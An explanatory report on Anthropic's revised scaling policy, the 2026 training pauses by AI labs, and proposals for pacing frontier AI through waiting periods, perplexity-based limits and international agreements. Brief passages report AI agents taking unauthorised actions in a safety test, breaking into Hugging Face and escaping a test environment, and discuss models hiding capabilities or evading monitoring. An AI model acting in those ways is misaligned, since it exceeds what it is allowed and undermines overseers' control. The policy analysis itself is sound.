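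| Has enough access and independence to sabotage work on AI safety | Report on its abilities, behaviour and monitoring | Make a strong argument that it won't carry out such sabotage |
| Automates or greatly speeds up AI research | Pursue ambitious security projects, log all critical development work and examine the model's alignment | Make a strong argument that covers state-backed thieves, malicious insiders (including the chief executive) and the model's own goals |

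Anthropic expects to meet the recommendations for known weapons and for sabotage, though it gives no guarantee. The gap is larger in the last row, where Anthropic says it can't promise on its own that AI this advanced will be safe.

A duty to delay survives in an appendix about competitors. It applies only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic at first defined as able to compress two years of AI progress, at the rate of 2018 to 2024, into one. The appendix covers three situations:

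- *Anthropic is clearly ahead.* It has such a model or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It must then have a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, and must delay development and release until it does. The duty ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- *Every close competitor is careful.* Anthropic has strong evidence that all of them can make such an argument. It must match or exceed their protection, and delay until it can.
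- *One competitor has a much better safeguard.* If Anthropic could adopt it at similar cost or less, it will make a significant effort to match the competitor's standard, but it won't necessarily delay.

Under version 3.0, Anthropic has no duty to delay if a close competitor is careless, which is the situation people worry about most. It also has no duty to delay if it can't tell how close or how careful its competitors are, and it concedes that it will often lack this information. Uncertainty had the opposite effect in 2025, when doubt about a model obliged Anthropic to add safeguards.

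### Goals and reports in place of a promise

Anthropic added two kinds of public document to make up for what it had removed. The first, a Frontier Safety Roadmap, lists safety goals with target dates. Anthropic doesn't regard the goals as hard commitments, but it publicly grades itself on them and says it will try not to weaken a goal just because it can't reach it.

One of Anthropic's goals was to find ways around its weapons classifiers at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty programme. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal with an automated system in October 2026, almost three months early. It had set the goal with only "moderate confidence". A goal like this can prompt useful work, though missing it wouldn't stop a model. In the roadmap, Anthropic now also promises a policy framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027,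 according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

The other new document is the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. It covers released models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks. Anthropic must estimate the danger that remains after its safeguards and explain why the benefits justify it. If Anthropic goes ahead largely because rivals are dangerous anyway, its board and its trust must both approve the report. Outside experts must review a report on a highly capable model if Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers can't judge its conclusions.

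Anthropic could therefore rate the risk as high in a published report and still release the model. That is more candid than most companies are about their products, but a report can't protect anyone unless someone who reads it can make the company stop.

### Versions 3.1 to 3.4

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026 and still listed version 3.4 as the latest on 2 December. None of the revisions restored the old duty, but version 3.1, in April, added a sentence on pausing. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) states that the company "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even where the appendix doesn't require it. Anthropic called this a clarification, since nothing had ever prevented it from pausing.

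Later in April, Anthropic gave its trust the power to request an outside review and approve the reviewers. This is a real check because the trust's members own no shares. In May, Anthropic redefined the threshold for new weapons. A model now reaches it if it can replace the rare specialists, perhaps a few hundred people worldwide, whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic also lowered the harm required by the definition from far worse than COVID-19 to at least comparable to it. In July, it narrowed the group of staff who see completely unredacted Risk Reports from everyone with regular clearance to at least 200 people.

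The threshold for automated AI research changed the most. By July a model could reach it in either of two ways. It could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. Or AI progress could double in speed, plausibly because of automation, and look likely to accelerate further. Anthropic gives an example of doubling. If a normal year brings three times the compute and methods three times as efficient, the combined gain is ninefold. Twice that speed means two such years in one, or

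$$9 \times 9 = 81$$

The second test can miss AI taking over most of the research. If human-led progress slowed for other reasons at the same time, the overall pace might stay flat, and Anthropic says it would then not count the threshold as crossed. It argues that a steady trend may simply continue, and that it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement. Two months later, Amodei wrote that AI was advancing drastically faster, mainly because it could help build its successors, which is close to what this threshold describes. Anthropic itself has to judge whether that speedup amounts to a doubling.

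### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic gave three main reasons for the rewrite: its thresholds had proved ambiguous, governments had done little, and it couldn't meet the strictest requirements alone.

Anthropic gives biology as an example of a risk that its tests left ambiguous. Its models pass most of the tests that it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high. Anthropic also supported a long trial in a real laboratory, and the results were unclear too. Such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish. The old policy already required safeguards in cases of doubt, so ambiguity wasn't a reason to drop the duty to pause. But the thresholds were also meant to persuade governments and other labs to act once a model crossed one, and that failed because few people are persuaded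 by "we can't rule it out".

Anthropic's stronger reason concerns acting alone. A report it cites from the research organisation RAND found that security able to stop the most capable states is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from national security agencies. A company that promised that level of security before going further might have to stop for years. Anthropic argued that if it stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. It could have kept the promise by making the higher levels easy to meet, but it thought that would go against the policy's purpose.

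This is the old argument about rivals, which holds only if they are close, careless and unlikely to slow down in response. Anthropic said that situation looked likely enough to prepare for, but it removed its general promise in advance, for every rival and threshold.

Williams and Freund also argue that Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a high threshold, because doing so would have required expensive safeguards or a pause. Without that requirement, they argue, the company can be honest about the danger.

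### GovAI's assessment

Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but warmed to it as they studied it. They saw three options for Anthropic. It could keep its promise, pause when necessary and fall behind. It could keep the promise but use the exception for rivals, which would tempt it to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small. Or it could drop the promise openly and offer more transparency. They preferred the third option, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

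They still thought the change made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking an explicit promise would have brought public scrutiny and perhaps regulators, and a pause would have credibly signaled danger, but an alarming paragraph in a Risk Report would do neither. They also worried that other companies, eleven of which had adopted frameworks like Anthropic's by then, would weaken their own policies without copying the new reports.

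Their best criticism is that Anthropic could have made more promises that depended little on what its competitors did. It could have guaranteed a minimum of staff or money for its safety goals, or required its board to approve every model above a certain level. They also argued that a company that blames a lack of regulation should campaign harder for regulation.

### The charge of a broken promise

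The harshest critics cared less about the new policy than about what people had believed about the old one. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, told Mowshowitz's readers that Anthropic employees had assured him more than a dozen times that the old policy bound the company. Some had told him they were ready to pause if they couldn't protect their models against state-backed hackers. When a critic complained in 2023 that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, who had helped draft it, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and accused the critic of not having read the policy.

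Hubinger later argued that he had said where the lines were, but hadn't said that they would never move. He conceded that people should now put less faith in the theory behind such policies. Holden Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic after the first version and led work on the third, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always been able to revise its policy and had always warned that it might do so if other developers didn't make similar commitments. He accepted that it had been easy to get the impression of a company "binding ourselves to the mast". Sam Bowman, another Anthropic researcher, said the company had misjudged how governments and rivals would behave. He said the new commitments still had some force because outsiders could check more of them.

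Karnofsky is right about what the old policy said, but Habryka has the better evidence about the impression it gave. Employees used the firmer reading to answer critics, and the company benefited from that reading without correcting it. Mowshowitz adds that the new policy goes further than the old exception. The exception let Anthropic relax its requirements once a rival had passed a threshold or was about to, while the new policy allows Anthropic to pass one first.

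Few of these critics wanted Anthropic to keep the old rules. Habryka thought them "obviously unworkable", and although he wanted the company to stop scaling and campaign for a general pause, he thought the policy would be an odd reason to do so. Mowshowitz was glad that Anthropic had admitted the change before breaking the promise in practice. Their complaint is that rivals and governments have less reason to rely on a lab's next commitment after it has withdrawn one. Mowshowitz said he would publicly admit he had been wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost to itself.

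### The pauses that did happen

The labs paused more in the second half of 2026 than scaling policies had ever made them, mostly because something had gone wrong. Altman said the break-in at Hugging Face had forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reported that OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks. Anthropic paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own. In one of them, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. The model initially believed that its surroundings were simulated, and it continued to believe this after finding evidence that it was connected to the real internet.

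On 30 November Amodei announced a longer delay. Anthropic had moved the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January (Gangwar 2026, *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*). Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the delay. He said he wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety" (Ortutay 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

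| Date | What the lab delayed | Length | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Anthropic: a finished model | Almost a week | Worry about biological weapons during testing |
| May 2025 | Anthropic: nothing announced for Claude Opus 4 | None | Tests couldn't rule out the ASL-3 threshold |
| Summer 2026 | OpenAI: some training | Two weeks | The Hugging Face break-in |
| Summer 2026 | Anthropic: training of unreleased models | Several weeks | Two incidents with its own models |
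| November 2026 | Anthropic: training of its next model | At least six weeks | A decision to improve security and alignment first |

Only the week in February 2025 came from the kind of test that scaling policies rely on. Anthropic had already dropped its general promise to hold back when it withheld Claude Mythos from the public in April 2026. Incidents seem to have influenced the labs more than thresholds did, perhaps because a break-in needs no interpretation. But a lab that relies on incidents learns of the danger only after the harm has started. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the summer's pauses were a good first step, but that the field needed predictable and verifiable pacing instead of "ad hoc decisions to slow down".

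The November delay comes closest to what the first scaling policy described, because Anthropic stopped to improve its security before training. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. But six weeks probably wouldn't satisfy Mowshowitz's test. The delay hasn't obviously hurt Anthropic so far, and its shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened that day.

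Anthropic also has not said what result would let it start. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying he might wait longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei also promised that Anthropic would stop altogether if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The 2023 policy at least tied stopping to a test, while these promises depend on what the company's leaders believe at the time.

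### What the law requires

California and the European Union have turned parts of these policies into legal duties, but neither has set a level of ability at which every developer must pause. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, report serious safety incidents, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. A company that wrote a pause into its framework would have to follow it, though it could also rewrite the framework. Anthropic meets its legal duties through a separate compliance document, so California can't necessarily enforce a promise in the company's scaling policy.

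The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce the risks of large-scale harm. They can show that they comply by following a code of practice, whose signatories agree to continue developing or selling a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. The European Commission can also ask a company to restrict or withdraw a model. But each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk and makes the first judgement of whether its model meets them.

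## Proposals to limit the rate of progress

In May 2023, four months before Anthropic published its scaling policy, OpenAI's Altman, Brockman and Sutskever suggested another kind of limit. They wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that developers could agree to hold the growth of frontier capabilities to "a certain rate per year", but they didn't say what the rate should be or how to measure it.

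A rate limit applies all the time, whereas a capability threshold restricts a lab only once a test shows danger. Suppose that today's best model scores 100 on a hypothetical scale and that models become dangerous at 150. Under a threshold policy, a lab that finds a much better training method may go from 100 to 149 in one step. A cap of 10 points a year would spread the same progress over almost five years and let researchers study models at 110, 120, 130 and 140. The cap helps even if nobody knows that the danger starts at 150.

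But a cap on yearly progress needs a scale on which 10 points means the same thing at every lab, while a threshold needs only a test for one ability. A cap also depends more on what rivals do. If a lab keeps to 10 points a year while a rival gains 20, it loses a 30-point lead in three years and then falls further behind every year.

Altman and his colleagues wanted an international authority, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, to back the cap. It would inspect any project above a certain level of capability or compute, and could track chips and electricity to check that projects complied. Less capable models would be exempt. They thought stopping superintelligence altogether would be very hard, because it would take "something like a global surveillance regime" and might fail even then. A cap is also hard to enforce, because inspectors still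 have to find secret projects. But countries would give up less under a cap than under a ban, so they would have less reason to cheat.

### Amodei's case for pacing

In June 2026, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Congress can take several years to act, while what he calls powerful AI might be only a year or two away. Safety advocates, including Anthropic, had so far mostly asked for transparency laws, export controls on chips and data on how AI affects jobs. He thought these measures were not enough, but they had "felt like all that was possible".

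The next month, employees of the AI companies went further. In an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Constantin (2026) counts 1,134 of these employees in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The tools would make a slowdown possible, and people could decide later whether to use them.

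Amodei adopted the phrase in September, seven months after Anthropic dropped its general promise to hold back dangerous models. He still thought a pause had "made little sense" in 2023, when the open letter asked for one, because nobody could have used the time well. He wrote that models then couldn't act coherently as agents and weren't capable of significant deception or cyberattacks, so researchers had little to study. By 2026 he considered current models "an almost endless gold mine" of insight into how to build AI well and how it goes wrong.

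He said he had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Amodei's view of 2023 is open to dispute. Holden Karnofsky thought at the time that researchers could learn a huge amount from the models they already had. Evaluators and lawmakers could also have used a pause to agree on how to measure progress, which they still hadn't done three years later. Even if Amodei was wrong about 2023, the case for slowing down in 2026 is no weaker, because researchers now have far more to study and less time to study it.

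Amodei's plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

- *Embedded evaluators.* Every frontier lab gives a team of outsiders ongoing access like that of its own employees. They check that the lab keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of training processes as well as finished models.
- *Coordination among democracies.* Frontier labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Amodei warned that some of this would be legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts what rivals may agree on.
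- *Global coordination.* Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance. In November he named China, and wanted the United States to keep its export controls while it negotiated.

A lab can take the first step alone, and Anthropic promised to. Without outside evaluators, a lab has no way to know whether its rivals are slowing down too, though evaluators don't slow development by themselves.

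If dangerous swarms were 6 to 12 months away, they could arrive between March and September 2027. But Amodei said in June that Congress might take years to act, and an agreement with China could easily take longer. Until then, the plan depends on what the labs do voluntarily.

### A wait before AI helps build the next AI

In a second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei outlined legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. The speed limit, the most concrete new idea, would require a lab that had trained a much stronger model to wait before using it to help build the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, citing Reuters, gives the proposed legal wait as 60 to 90 days. Anthropic would begin with 14 days, as an experiment.

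A fixed wait makes more difference as AI speeds up. Suppose, with invented figures, that a lab's next four models take 120, 60, 30 and 15 days to build because each model takes over more of the work. If the lab must wait before each new model can help, and makes no progress in the meantime, the schedule changes like this:

| Wait for each model | Time to build all four | Time between the third and fourth |
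|---|---|---|
| None | 225 days | 15 days |
| 14 days | 281 days | 29 days |
| 60 days | 465 days | 75 days |
| 90 days | 585 days | 105 days |

A 90-day wait would keep new models at least three months apart, however good they become at AI research. Evaluators would always have at least that long to examine the latest model. In practice the delay would be shorter than in the table, because a lab could keep working with its older models during the wait.

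A lab could also weaken the rule by changing how much it improves each model. If the wait applies only to a "much stronger" model, the lab can avoid it by releasing ten small improvements instead. If the wait applies to every new model, the lab can train fewer models and make each jump larger, which is the danger people see in an overhang. Lawmakers would therefore need to measure how much stronger one model is than another, as they would for a yearly cap.

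Anthropic's own wait applies to each model that advances the frontier, and only to research meant to make future models more capable, so the new model can presumably work on alignment from the first day. However, the wait is only two weeks, which is very short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumed for argument's sake that six more generations of Claude would follow once recursive self-improvement took off. With six generations, 14-day waits would add 12 weeks in total, while 90-day waits would add almost a year and a half.

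### Measuring progress by prediction

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers compare models by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argued for this scale on the grounds that most of the intelligence in modern AI comes from one simple process, training a system to predict a very large body of text. Pachocki published OpenAI's own scores, although they showed competitors where the company stood.

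To calculate perplexity, testers show the model a hidden text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and record the probability, p, that it gave to each token that actually came next. Over N tokens,

$$\text{log-perplexity} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i$$

Engineers also call this quantity the loss. Suppose the hidden text has three tokens, and a weak model gave the right ones probabilities of 50, 80 and 20 percent. Its log-perplexity is 0.84. Raising e, about 2.718, to that power gives a perplexity of 2.3, so on average the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.3 equally likely tokens. A stronger model that gave 60, 90 and 30 percent would have lower, and therefore better, scores, with a log-perplexity of 0.61 and a perplexity of 1.8.

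In a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), Pachocki expected "further transformative capabilities" when models reached a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7. That is a perplexity of about 2, or roughly the uncertainty of a coin toss for each token. He said he didn't know what the new capabilities would be, but he expected current methods of checking alignment to get worse and models to become more aware of being tested. He proposed "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, which developers would promise not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI well enough. One milestone he suggested was a successor to the current practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning.

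Altman and Brockman backed the idea on 30 November, hours after Amodei's second essay appeared. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* still called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", but proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved and people's own abilities grew. Altman and Brockman argued that labs needed shared rules, or cautious ones would fall behind. OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from its test environment, and they said the pause had come "at a real competitive cost". Constantin points out that they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a lab that ignored it.

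This proposal sets a series of shared thresholds rather than a speed limit. Developers never have to slow down if they reach each safety milestone early, but if a milestone takes two years, all of them wait two years. The proposal keeps progress steady only if the thresholds are close together, because otherwise a lab could make a large jump between one and the next.

### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve in return and offered to collaborate on shared measures. He called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after the first stage of training, but he thought it had three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

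It leaves out the second stage, reinforcement learning. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's post, gives his figures for several OpenAI models, scored on Anthropic's overall measure of capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3 in the same way.

| Model | Loss after the first stage | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Roughly the same as o1 and o3 | 127 |
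| o1 | Almost the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | Roughly the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |

A limit based on loss could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing o3, the more capable model. It would also have missed most of OpenAI's progress over almost three years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noticed that OpenAI's scores hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Since GPT-5.3 they have improved quickly again. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that this pattern may partly result from how OpenAI measured the scores, and OpenAI concedes that it had little unseen text to test on.

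Kaplan's second objection is that labs could cheat. Companies normally want to do well on a test, but this limit would give a lab a reason to make its loss look worse than it is. The lab could easily change its training so that the model predicted text less well but remained just as useful.

His remaining worry is that limiting the first stage, though meant to gain time for alignment, would push labs to do more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce misaligned models. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. According to Lorica, Anthropic also warned that labs could use the time to find better ways to train models. Capabilities could then jump as soon as the limit loosened.

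Comparing two labs' scores is difficult because Anthropic breaks text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does. Suppose two models each give a sentence a total probability of 1 in 16. If one lab splits the sentence into four tokens, its model has a perplexity of 2. If the other splits it into eight, its model has a perplexity of 1.4 and looks much stronger, although both predicted the sentence equally well. Labs could correct for this by measuring loss per character, as long as they all used the same hidden text.

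Kaplan wanted to track three other things alongside loss: a model's overall capabilities after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI was speeding up AI research. These are closer to what people fear, but labs can game them too. A company near its limit could test a model with poor tools, or the model might hide what it can do. Loss is at least hard for the model to fake, and using it avoids disputes about which tasks belong in the test. Ajeya Cotra of METR considers perplexity a natural measure for many kinds of pacing. One of Cotra's colleagues thought it was much better than compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from more efficient methods.

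The two companies disagree less than they appear to in the exchange. Pachocki had asked from the start for limits based on "perplexity and other measurements", and Kaplan's objections apply mainly to a limit based on loss alone. If a limit used several measures, a lab would have to manipulate all of them to hide a large advance, and embedded evaluators could look for signs of manipulation.

### Why an agreement weakens with time

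Amodei's third step requires rival governments to trust an agreement for years. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan explains why this gets harder as compute grows. If one of two countries cheats on a joint pause, the other has to detect it and respond before the cheating country gains a decisive advantage.

At first the country that is six months behind would need 12 months to catch up in secret, because it makes most of its progress by copying the leader and has less to copy as the gap closes. Its monthly progress is

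$$\dot{F}_B = R + \delta\,(F - F_B)$$

Here F is the leader's capability, F_B is the follower's, R is the follower's progress from its own research, and δ is the fraction of the gap that it closes each month by copying. In Gan's scenario the gap is 0.0585 on a scale where 1 marks the end of takeoff. At first the follower gains 0.0062 a month from copying and only 0.0014 from its own research.

After two years of compliance, both countries have 16 times as much compute. Gan assumes that this makes research four times as fast, so the follower's own work would provide 0.0056 a month, while copying would still provide 0.0062. The follower could catch up in 5.74 months instead of 12. The leader therefore has less than half the time to react, even though neither country has cheated and the gap is unchanged.

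With less time to react, a country must monitor its rival more closely to deter cheating. In the scenario, cooperation lasts 18.9 months. By then the catch-up time has fallen to 6.89 months, and monitoring would cost at least one country more than it gains from cooperating. Halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation to 31.8 months, while doubling it makes cooperation impossible from the start. Cooperation lasts 25.5 months if each country can verify that the other is using the pause for safety research, because reducing the danger makes the agreement worth more to both.

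The AI Futures Project has proposed a much longer pause in its Plan A. The United States and China would hold AI at the level of top human experts from 2035 to 2040, with inspectors counting chips and auditing data centres. That is more than three times as long as cooperation lasts in Gan's main example, though the comparison is rough because Gan's scenario is imagined and its countries stop much earlier in takeoff. But the mechanism doesn't depend on the exact numbers. If both countries also stopped adding compute, the follower's catch-up time would no longer shrink, so a lasting agreement probably has to limit chips as well as training.

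Gan also found that if only the leading country adopts a monthly ceiling on risk and the follower keeps racing, the danger from the leader's AI falls but the danger for the world as a whole rises. A rule that delays the use of new models in research, much like Amodei's waiting period, has the same effect. Both rules slow the leader most towards the end of takeoff, when the follower can catch up with a very capable system and less safety knowledge. The result depends on Gan's assumption that the follower learns about safety half as fast as the leader. It suggests that coordination among democracies could increase global danger if global coordination never follows, although such coordination could still help if China is further behind than the scenario assumes or slows down for its own reasons.

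### Regulatory capture, self-regulation and a full stop

Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. Anthropic would find some of the rules easier to meet than its rivals would, because it already has embedded evaluators and large companies can afford audits better than new ones. But the waiting period most disadvantages whichever lab has the strongest model. A cap on the frontier would also constrain only the leader, letting followers catch up. The charge is therefore fairer against the plan's testing rules than against its limits on speed.

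The writer Dave Karpf raised a similar objection in September but wanted stricter government regulation. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepted that Amodei was sincere. But Anthropic was winning the race, and Karpf observed that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". He thought letting the industry design its own regulation was a mistake, whatever its leaders intended.

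Karpf's best argument is about the embedded evaluators, whom Amodei had compared to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Karpf pointed out that banks accept supervisors because the government requires them to and can impose heavy fines. He also asked who would pay the evaluators. If they earned a fifth of what Anthropic's staff earned for similar work, they would eventually apply for jobs there. If they earned the same, the money would come from people with a stake in the company. He expected the evaluators to be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed.

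By November, Amodei wanted the law to require embedded evaluators, which would address Karpf's point about compulsion. That requirement would not settle who pays the evaluators or who decides what happens after they report a problem. A public regulator could pay them from a levy on the labs and decide how to act on their reports, so that no company could dismiss an evaluator whose findings it disliked.

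Häggström wants the labs to stop. He compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon without knowing where the edge is. After the September essay, he thought Amodei was offering to slow down to 50. After the 14-day pledge, he changed the figure to 85. His comparison is persuasive if AI becomes catastrophic without warning, because slowing down would not prevent the catastrophe. But if dangerous behaviour appears first in milder forms, as it did in the summer of 2026, slower development gives people a better chance to notice the danger and stop in time.

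Amodei replied in general terms that stopping is "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, because the benefits are so great, and because he believes people can build it safely. The argument about authoritarian states also applies to a strict speed limit, unless those states accept the limit too. He also admitted a conflict in Anthropic's position, because leading gives the company more influence over others but speeds up the whole field.

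### What had taken effect by early December 2026

Anthropic had started working with embedded evaluators, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement between the government and leading companies, encouraged similar steps elsewhere. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The United States and China had agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents. It could help each country interpret the other's accidents, but it didn't restrict what either could build.

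Anthropic's waiting period and the delay to its next model were the only measures that directly affected pace, and the company could end either one. No lab had accepted a numerical limit on how capable its next model could be.

| Kind of measure | In effect or agreed | Only proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Outside checks | Embedded evaluators at Anthropic; auditors at six companies by 31 December | A law requiring embedded evaluators at all frontier labs |
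| Time between models | Anthropic's 14-day wait and a delay of at least six weeks to its next model | A legal wait of 60 to 90 days |
| Measuring progress | Loss curves published by OpenAI and Anthropic | Common limits based on perplexity and other measures |
| Growth in capabilities | Nothing | OpenAI's yearly cap of 2023 |
| Relations with China | A hotline for incidents | A verified agreement on pace |
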